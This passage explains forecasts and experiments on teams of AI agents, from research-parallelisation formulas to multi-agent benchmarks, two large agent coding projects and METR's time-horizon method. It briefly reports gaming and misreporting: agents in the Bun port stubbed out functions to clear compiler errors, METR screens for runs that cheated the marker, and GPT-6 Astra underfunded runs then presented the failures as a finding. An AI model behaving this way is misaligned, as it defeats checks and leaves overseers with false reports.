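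Forecasters use very different values of λ. The AI Futures Project's model sets it at about 0.5 by default for coding labour, and one forecaster with a similar model prefers a value between 0.1 and 0.3. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, which they take from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who also assumed it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) allows any value up to 1 and applies it to labour and research computing power together. Chan and colleagues get 1.40 by averaging estimates that Ho and Whitfill made from the history of three subfields of AI. A value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress.

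| λ | Used by | What 10,000 copies count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | one forecaster's estimate | 3 to 16 |
| 0.5 | AI Futures Project, for coding | 100 |
| 0.7 | Davidson's takeoff model | 630 |
| 0.75 | MacAskill and Moorhouse | 1,000 |
| 1.40 | Chan and colleagues | 400,000 |

The highest figure comes from data, but it is probably too high. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. Ho and Whitfill also measured labour by counting the people who published papers, which could make the result too high or too low.

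Lowering the exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 in Davidson's takeoff model delays full automation by five years if everything else stays at his best guesses, according to the post *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*. With his more aggressive settings, the delay is two years.

λ describes crowding at one moment. A second parameter, β (unrelated to the β in the coding formula), describes how much harder ideas become to find over time. For instance, AI developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses this as an example of an easy gain that nobody can make twice. Chan and colleagues divide λ by β to get a number called r. If r is above 1, a fully automated AI workforce grows fast enough to outrun the growing difficulty, and progress accelerates. Their averages give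 r of about 1.4, enough to make progress ten times as fast within a year and a half if no other bottleneck appears. The uncertainty is large, though, and the 90% intervals for two of the three subfields include values below 1.

The formula's weakest point is that it sets no limit on how much faster a larger group can work. Suppose a robot factory's engineers need a year to double its productivity. With λ = 0.5, the formula implies that 2.8 billion times as many engineers could do it in ten minutes. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) uses a similar factory to argue that no number of today's engineers with today's tools could do this, because they would have to build and test one round of changes before planning the next.

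Trammell proposes that the useful amount of research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing and recombining their work. Examples of that technology would include a simulator that lets engineers test many factory layouts at once and software that coordinates a team of AI agents. If the technology improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual models still hold. If it lags somewhat, an explosion comes more slowly, and if it lags badly, progress speeds up once but doesn't keep accelerating. Trammell suggests measuring this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for the same length of time. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a milder correction, in which researchers take the easily divided tasks first and λ falls as the number of researchers grows.

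These models also treat better AI mainly as equivalent to having more AIs. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent. Chan and colleagues suspect that mediocre researchers, like Bostrom's hack writers, might be unable to replace one genius no matter how many there are, so a gain in skill could be worth more than any increase in numbers. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an explosion requires sufficient returns from both efficiency and capability, so the weaker of the two determines whether it happens.

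### Long chains

If a job has k steps and each one succeeds with probability q, the chance of getting through all of them is:

P(success) = q^k

A worker who gets 99% of steps right completes a chain of 100 steps 37% of the time and a chain of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

A group can make up for some of its members' mistakes by checking their work. If five copies each do the whole 100-step job and a reliable test at the end identifies any success, the group succeeds about 90% of the time. With the same method, the 1,000-step job would need about 16,000 copies for a 50% chance of success. Checking every step works much better. A checker that catches nine mistakes in ten, and sends the step back each time, raises the success rate to 90% for 100 steps and 36% for 1,000. This is about as good as using a worker that makes a tenth as many mistakes.

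The formula assumes that any uncaught mistake makes the project fail and that mistakes are independent. Real projects often survive small mistakes, so the formula is too pessimistic about them. But a wrong assumption at the start can spoil every later step without being noticed, and a checker that is a copy of the worker may share that assumption.

More skilled workers also find ways to solve a problem in fewer steps. The essay *Intermediate Superintelligence*, written when GPT-4 was new, illustrates this with a puzzle about how far a fly travels as it shuttles between two cyclists riding towards each other. A solver can add up the fly's ever-shorter trips as an infinite series, or notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, in which time the fly covers 15 miles. A poor planner who uses twice as many steps and takes twice as long over each one needs four times as long. If the time doubled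 in this way at each of five levels of a large project, the project would take 32 times as long.

*The Innovation-Complexity Trade-off*, an economics paper, applies similar reasoning to products. In its model, a good such as a Swiss watch has many parts that must all be right, so greater complexity makes a flaw more likely and produces a few superstar firms among many mediocre ones.

### What copies gain and what they lose

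All these formulas apply to people as well as AIs. What differs is how cheaply a group can add members and keep them informed. Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power, including faster reading and thinking, larger working memories, and the freedom to move to better hardware. The most important for a collective are probably these two:

- **Lossless copying:** A company can copy an AI's memory as well as its program. It can train one instance as a specialist, start thousands of copies when it needs them, and stop them afterwards without losing anything.
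- **Sharing experience:** Instances can swap records of what they have learned, as Bostrom expected, and identical ones can even pool the raw adjustments that training makes to their networks. Watching somebody else's decisions isn't always enough to learn how to make them, however.

Copying an AI removes a common bottleneck in human teams, where sometimes only one person understands some part of the project. It also lets a group grow much faster. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Bloom's group that improving computer chips at the historical rate takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades, whereas a company with enough chips could start 20 times as many AI instances within hours by putting other work on hold.

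Fast communication could change how groups are organised. A group of 100 people contains 4,950 possible pairs, and a group of 10,000 contains about 50 million. Because that is too many for everyone to talk directly, large firms pass information through managers. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee and would need fewer layers of management. That would make coordination easier, but the AI instances would still have to agree on who does what and combine their work.

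Above all, copies lack diversity. Trammell thinks a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, because all hundred would have shared the same biases. He considers this lack of diversity a severe limitation of present AI teams. But he expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones, because neural networks are easier to alter than brains.

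Giving each copy a different role in its instructions may not be enough to produce real specialisation. Genewein and colleagues describe much of the specialisation in current AI groups as superficial, with the same general-purpose model assigned several job titles, and note that the gains often come from working in parallel. They leave open whether a group of near-identical language models can achieve anything like the combined insight of people with different training.

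### What groups of people show

Psychologists have studied the gap between what a group could do and what it does for more than a century. Ivan Steiner summed it up in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972):

actual productivity = potential productivity − losses from faulty process

The French engineer Max Ringelmann had found an early example. In his figures, each member of a group of eight exerted about half as much force as a person working alone. Steiner attributed such losses to poor coordination and weak motivation. Copies of an AI may not put in less effort when working in a group, but they can duplicate each other's work.

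In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues investigated whether some groups are generally better than others, as some people are. They tested 699 people in groups of two to five on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. In the first study, with 40 groups of three, a single factor accounted for 43% of the differences in scores. A group's score on this factor had a correlation of 0.52 with how well it later played draughts against a computer.

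The members' intelligence seemed to matter surprisingly little. Across both studies, their average intelligence correlated at only 0.15 with the group factor, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of 0.26), and worse if a few people did most of the talking.

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta got a very different result in *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017). In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and neither turn-taking nor the number of women helped. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data the same year and argued that the evidence for a general group factor was weak. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues responded with a much larger analysis, *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human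 Groups* (2021), which combined 22 studies with 5,279 people. They again found a general factor, and how the members worked together predicted this factor better than their individual skill did.

The larger sample supports the view that organisation matters, but the team that proposed the factor also ran that analysis, so it isn't an independent replication. Estimates of the effect of members' skill range from 2% to 80%, so its size is still uncertain. All these studies tested small groups on short tasks, so they provide little evidence about a company with 100,000 instances.

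Part of the dispute does not arise for AIs, because copies of the same model with the same tools are equally skilled. If two collectives have the same number of these copies, any lasting difference in performance must come from how they are organised. Researchers can vary the organisation while holding the members fixed, which is nearly impossible with people.

### How many weak members replace a strong one?

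The formulas show how many weak members it takes to replace a strong one. In the table below, the weak member works half as fast as the strong one, succeeds half as often, has half the advantage over a coin toss, or makes twice as many mistakes. All the figures assume independent errors, so they are optimistic for copies of one model.

| Job | Strong member | Weak member | Weak members needed per strong member |
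|---|---|---|---|
| Fully divisible work | full speed | half speed | 2 |
| Repeated attempts with a reliable checker | succeeds 10% of the time | succeeds 5% of the time | about 2 |
| Yes-or-no questions, decided by vote | right 60% of the time | right 55% of the time | about 4 |
| Research with λ = 0.5 | full speed | half speed | 4 |
| 1,000-step chain, checked only at the end | 1% of steps wrong | 2% of steps wrong | about 26,000 |
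| Work that is 90% divisible, done by 1,000 strong members | full speed | half speed | no number is enough |
| A problem that only the strong member can solve | some chance | no chance | no number is enough |

A group can make up for its workers' lower skill by adding relatively few extra workers when they can split a job into separate parts, or when each worker has some chance of success and a test can recognise a success. Searching a large program for security holes meets both conditions. The number of extra workers needed rises steeply when mistakes accumulate undetected.

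AI research includes both kinds of work. Writing code that has to pass a test belongs near the top of the table, while deciding which experiment should get a month of a company's computing power belongs near the bottom. Nobody can easily check that decision, and a thousand copies of an AI may all favour the same bad idea. So a group of mediocre AIs large enough to qualify as an Automated Coder would probably still fall well short of a superhuman AI researcher.

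## What have experiments with teams of AIs found?

Experiments can show how far real models follow these formulas, but many experiments compare a team with a single agent that makes fewer calls to a model. Five agents that talk for three rounds make about fifteen calls, while a single agent that answers straight away makes one. If the team does better, the reason could be teamwork or the fourteen extra calls. A single agent can also use extra calls, by thinking for longer or by answering several times and taking a vote.

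### Teamwork or extra computing?

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a rule for interpreting comparisons between teams and single models. If a team does no better than a single model that used the same amount of computing or less, teamwork gained nothing. If the team does better, the gain can be attributed to teamwork only if the single model had at least as much computing. Any other result is inconclusive.

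In a 2025 experiment by Choi and colleagues, which *PACE* re-analyses, teams of five AI agents gained accuracy by voting on their answers, then lost some of that gain by debating. Across 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time. A plain vote among the five agents' answers, taken before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time. After the agents debated, accuracy fell to 71.5%.

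Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies. Teams had beaten a single quick answer in 123 cases, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the teams were compared with several answers from one model. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than single models that gave several answers or had a matched budget.

One theoretical reason to expect this is that passing information along a chain of messages can lose some of it but can't add any, so an agent that reads everything has at least as much information as one that reads a colleague's summary. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested this on questions that require several facts in turn, such as where the director of a certain film was born. They used three families of models (Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama and Gemini 2.5) and several team designs. When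 both sides got the same number of thinking tokens (the word fragments a model writes while it reasons), the single agent matched or beat the teams.

The argument assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of everything it reads. Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when they can use more compute, or when the single agent doesn't make perfect use of what it reads, for instance because the material is too long for it to keep track of.

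Some equal-budget comparisons favour teams over a single model. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that debate beat voting by 1.3 points on the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro, with comparable compute. Mixture-of-agents, in which some models read and combine the answers of others, beat voting by 2.7 points. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tried both methods on the same exam with a different model, and neither beat voting at an equal number of tokens. The differences are small enough that the choice of model could easily reverse them. Some of the 2.7-point gain may also come from combining models with different knowledge, and a vote among those same models might produce that part of the gain without discussion.

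Experiments that allow only a few calls may understate the benefits of teams. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs together with proofs that they are correct. When its agents worked one after another, starting a second copy of the system after about 22 calls worked better than letting the first continue. A version that split each proof into smaller goals and shared the results kept benefiting from extra calls up to about 1,200. The second result is more relevant to a company with a full data centre.

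### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran one of the broadest comparisons so far. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models) on six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. Most teams had three working agents, organised in one of four ways:

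- **Independent:** the agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs together without checking them or taking a vote.
- **Centralised:** a coordinator hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- **Decentralised:** the agents debate as equals.
- **Hybrid:** there is a coordinator, but the agents can also talk to each other.

The table gives average success rates across the models.

| Tasks | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
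|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Office work | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| Command-line jobs | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

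The financial questions were easy to divide among agents. One could read company filings while another read the news and a third looked at the effect on operations. In the Minecraft tasks, an agent had to make an object from materials, and each step depended on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the wall. The team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the materials, though neither job needed a separate agent, and it used up its budget on messages.

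The budgets were probably not equal. Kim and colleagues report that every system got about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but their settings allowed 10 steps for a single agent, 27 in total for three debating agents, and 45 in total for three agents under a coordinator. Single agents also had nearly the same success rate as hybrid teams but five times as many successes per token, so the hybrid teams must have used nearly five times as many tokens.

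By the rule in *PACE*, this makes the planning result more reliable than the financial analysis result, because the teams did much worse at planning despite their larger budget. Some of the gain on financial analysis may come from the extra steps. The results for bug fixing and command-line jobs are also uncertain, because each is based on only 20 tasks.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not of the increase in wrong answers. Independent teams failed at 63% of tasks and single agents at 53%, so the teams failed only about 1.2 times as often. Nobody picked out the best of the independent teams' answers, so their results are a poor guide to what many attempts and a reliable checker could do.

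A team with a bigger budget can still do useful work that one agent can't. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a lead agent that splits a question among helpers, which search the web at the same time. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the cheaper Sonnet 4 as helpers, the team scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal test. When asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team found the answers by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

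The team had a much larger budget than the single agent. Anthropic's agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its teams use about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as one agent. Anthropic thinks teams work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance.

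However, a single agent might not have been able to use four times as many tokens well, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Each helper has its own limit, so a team can process more in total. Tran and Kiela predicted this exception. For broad searches, dividing the work lets a system make good use of more tokens, and a rater who compared systems only at equal token budgets would miss most of its value.

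### How many agents?

Controlled experiments on team size stop at very small numbers. Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five under a coordinator. They fitted a curve to the number of turns (each a round of reasoning and response) that a team of n agents takes:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

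A single agent took about 7 turns, and the curve gives 157 turns for a team of ten. If the budget is fixed, each agent soon has too little left for its own thinking as the team grows. But the curve describes teams that hold discussions. A group whose members rarely need to talk could grow much larger.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds an optimum of about eight agents for building applications, the team size at which each agent uses the fewest tokens. Total token use still rises with every added agent, so smaller teams use fewer tokens overall, and a team of eight doesn't necessarily write the best software.

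### Experts who get averaged away

Copies of one model share the same blind spots, so a team of different models should have an advantage. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of four, drawn from models such as GPT-5, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.5. For each question, the members gave their opinions, discussed it freely for four rounds and then voted. The test used 100 questions from each benchmark.

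| Benchmark | Best single model | Team | Team told whom to trust | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad exam) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

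The paper's main result is that teams fall 6% to 41% short of their "expert", meaning whichever member did best on each question. No real model achieves the expert's score, which is shown in the last column. Compared with the best single model, the teams were about level on four benchmarks and ten points worse at mathematics. The teams used roughly twenty contributions per question, while the single model used one.

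When the experimenters told teams which member was strongest on each question, the teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. Nobody would normally have that information, since it comes from marking the members' answers. But the result shows that the teams had useful knowledge that did not come out in their discussions.

AI teams seem to do worse than their best member because they tend to compromise. In an exercise from research on human teams, members imagine they have crashed on the moon and rank 15 items by how much each would help them survive. One agent had the expert explanations. Even when the others knew which agent was the expert, they proposed rankings halfway between the expert's and their own, and the team's error was 82% higher than the expert's. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. Teams of four did worse than pairs, and teams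 of eight did worse still.

The moon exercise used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, small models from 2024, and newer models may be better at deferring to an expert. The teams' tendency not to defer also protected them. When the experimenters told one member to sabotage the ranking, that member did little damage.

Mixing strong and weak models of the same general type hasn't helped much either. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. The mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model. The mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, a difference too small to mean much on 100 tasks.

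### Benchmarks built for teams

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that researchers often demonstrate team methods on benchmarks designed for one agent. A correct answer on such a benchmark doesn't show whether cooperation helped. The survey recommends also measuring how much time the parallel work saved, how many agents did anything useful, and how much of their communication was redundant.

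Several benchmarks from 2026 require cooperation:

- ***CooperBench* (2026)** gives two coding agents a feature each to add to the same program, where their changes may conflict. Pairs based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that built both features.
- **ALEM**, from *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), puts copies of one model in a simulated world and scores coordination separately from basic competence. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 17.5% for coordination at the hardest setting, about the same as much simpler agents that had trained there for a billion steps. Two weaker models scored higher for coordination than for basic competence, so the two abilities don't always go together.
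- ***AgentWorld* (2026)** has 100 tasks in an online role-playing game, each of which needs between 3 and 20 agents with different roles. The game handles fine movements such as placing blocks, so that clumsy control doesn't drown out the effect of good cooperation.
- **The Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark**, from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), has 160 public tasks and 80 held back for evaluation, based on such things as accident reports, clinical cases and negotiations. It scores one model as a teammate. General capability predicts much of the result, but models with nearly the same general capability differ by up to 11 points.

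A score on the last of these describes an individual AI, even though measuring it takes a team. CooperBench comes closer to rating a collective, but its teams have only two members. None of the four tests anything close to the thousands of instances in takeoff forecasts.

### Sixteen agents and a compiler

Much larger teams have done real work, though without a controlled comparison. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler could compile the core of the Linux operating system and passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

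The agents wrote the compiler without a coordinator or day-to-day direction from Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. Each agent picked whatever problem seemed most obvious and created a small file to claim it, so that no other agent would start on it. Carlini specified some of the design and gave a few agents special jobs, such as removing duplicated code, but he put most of his effort into the tests. He collected good test suites, watched for mistakes the agents kept making, and wrote new tests to catch them. When new features started to break old ones, he added an automatic check to prevent this.

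Hundreds of separate failing tests are easy to divide among 16 agents, but compiling Linux was one huge task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' work, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the Linux files and the new compiler a random selection. If the result failed, the fault had to be in that selection, so different agents could look for different bugs. A person devised this way of dividing the work, and it relied on a finished product that already did what the agents were trying to do.

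The compiler relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with every optimisation turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of its faults but only partly succeeded. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. One point Willison took from the review is that design and stewardship matter more when AI automates the implementation.

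### Sixty-four agents and a port

The second case was bigger and had a more useful result. Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, had about 535,000 lines of code in the programming language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026), who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, describes how he moved it to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, with about 64 instances running at peak, and the work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

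The agents had an unusually clear target. The old program defined what every part of the new one should do, and Bun's tests, which made over a million individual checks, were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions. The Rust compiler also gave feedback, at one stage listing about 16,000 errors, or 250 for each of the 64 instances.

For every change, one instance wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes without the writer's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. This reduces the risk that a reviewer will accept the writer's mistaken assumption, though both were copies of the same model.

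Sumner was heavily involved. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* observes that the resulting instructions are the kind that make sense to a Rust expert. For most of the 11 days, he watched the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, the agents wiped out each other's unsaved work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later they got rid of compiler errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders, so he told the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

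The new version passed the full test suite on all six platforms but had 19 known faults that the old version didn't have. The team has since fixed them. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which confirms that the port is in everyday use.

Neither project included a run by one agent with the same budget, so we can't tell how much the team structure contributed. Running 64 instances at once must have saved a great deal of time, but we don't know whether one instance could have produced equally good code in a year or two. Both projects were also the type of work that suits a group best, with many separate pieces and a reliable test for each.

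### Do better models need teams less?

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops paying off once a single agent can do about 45% of the tasks. Their results for three newer models, all on web research, fit this pattern:

| Model | One agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% |

There is little reason to trust the 45% figure as a general rule. The statistical model behind it includes a term for how the benefit of extra agents shrinks as the single agent improves, but that term is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for there being only six sets of tasks (p = 0.105). The paper cites a stronger result in support (p = 0.004), but that result is for a different term, which shows only that teams tend to do well on the same tasks as single agents. The main results also include exceptions. Debate helped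 slightly with office work, where single agents already scored 63%, and a coordinator hurt performance on command-line jobs, where single agents scored 34%.

The general direction is still plausible, and a simple model in *PACE* explains why. Suppose each round of discussion corrects a share a of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones. Discussion then raises accuracy only if accuracy is below:

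a / (a + b)

If each round of discussion corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, accuracy moves toward a limit of 67%. Agents that start at 50% gain five points from a round, while agents that start at 80% lose four because they have more right answers to spoil. Better models may also be harder to talk out of a right answer, which would raise the limit, so discussion could still help as models improve.

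As models improve, a team's lead over one agent on a fixed set of tasks will usually shrink, if only because there is less left to gain. But better members also let a team attempt larger jobs. Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same compiler project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. Anthropic also found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling the older model's token budget did. With a stronger model, a team is unnecessary for a job like looking up one company's directors, but it becomes worth assembling 64 instances for a job that no team of earlier models could have finished.

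## How can a level be tied to existing benchmarks?

Carlini's compiler shows that a team of Claude instances could finish one very large job. A capability level is a claim about a whole class of jobs, so supporting it with test results takes several steps.

### From a test score to a grade

Suppose a rater wants to know whether an AI keeps small firms' accounts as well as the median bookkeeper.

1. **Sample the work.** The rater lists what bookkeepers do and draws test jobs in the same proportions. If every job is typing in invoices, the result applies only to typing in invoices.
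2. **Measure people.** A group of working bookkeepers does the same jobs from the same instructions, and the rater records how well they do and how long they take.
3. **Fix the tools and the budget.** The AI gets a stated scaffold and a limit on time and tokens.
4. **Choose the cut-off and the reliability.** For example, the AI's accounts must be at least as good as the median bookkeeper's on at least half the jobs. The rater should settle this before seeing any results.
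5. **State the uncertainty.**

The last step often decides whether the AI is awarded the level. If the AI passes 36 of 60 jobs, its score is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 72%, so it may not have reached the level. If it passed 144 of 240 jobs, the interval would be 54% to 66%, and the rater could award the level. Running the AI four times on the original 60 jobs would help much less, because it would probably fail many of the same jobs each time.

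A model with a respectable benchmark score can still fail to reach a level if the cut-off is strict. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models some of the regular work of the research group Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked it as they would mark an employee's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the marking criteria on average. But Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it, so both models score zero if the measure is finished work that the employer would accept. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

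The choice of tasks also affected that result. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Dropping each task once an AI masters it keeps a test useful for detecting progress, but the test then can't measure what share of a job the AI can do.

### METR's time horizon

METR has the best-known method for tying test results to human work. It measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task the AI can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method used up to the summer of 2026.

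The tasks come from RE-Bench, HCAST and a set of shorter tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can mark. A task also has to be one coherent piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems could be divided among many people or instances. This rule keeps the measure close to individual ability, since a company can't raise its AI's horizon just by running more copies on separate problems.

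METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people succeed in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the task counts as four hours long. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

METR then chooses a scaffold for the AI by trying it on a small set of practice tasks. After that, the AI attempts each of the real tasks six times, within a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check for runs in which the AI cheated the marking program, and for runs that ran out of budget. Finally, METR fits a curve that gives the AI's chance of success on a task of any length:

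P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log2 h − log2 t)))

- **t** is the time the task takes a person.
- **h** is the AI's 50% horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.
- **β** is how steeply the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length.

METR finds the h and β that best match the AI's successes and failures. An invented AI with h = 10 hours and β = 0.6 would have these chances:

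| Time the task takes a person | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 88% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%:

h80 = h × 2^(−1.39/β)

Here that is two hours, a fifth of the 50% horizon. An employer who needs dependable work would want an even higher success rate, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. A few faulty tasks could also ruin the result, since an AI can't reach 99% if one task in fifty is impossible.

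A two-hour horizon means that an AI succeeds, on average, at half of the tasks that take people two hours. AIs are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Their chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people who are new to the project. An engineer who already knew the code might need far less than two hours, so METR compares its tasks with work for a new hire or a freelancer.

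### How firm are the horizons?

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in the human timings included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that many professionals fail. A systematic error in the timings as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

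Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

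Small choices in the analysis matter more once AIs pass most of the tasks. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, while earlier models' horizons changed less.

### Longer tasks and missing baselines

Most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR (2026). For an AI that passes nearly all of them, a curve with a twenty-hour horizon would fit the results about as well as one with a two-hundred-hour horizon. By May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

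In November METR published results on new, harder tasks, some of which should take people far longer than its earlier ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. The best figure in March 2025 was about one hour. The paper estimates that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, which would multiply them by ten each year. Ngo had guessed that t in his t-AGI scale would take a year and a half to grow tenfold. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

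The models did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement, although they are improving there too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

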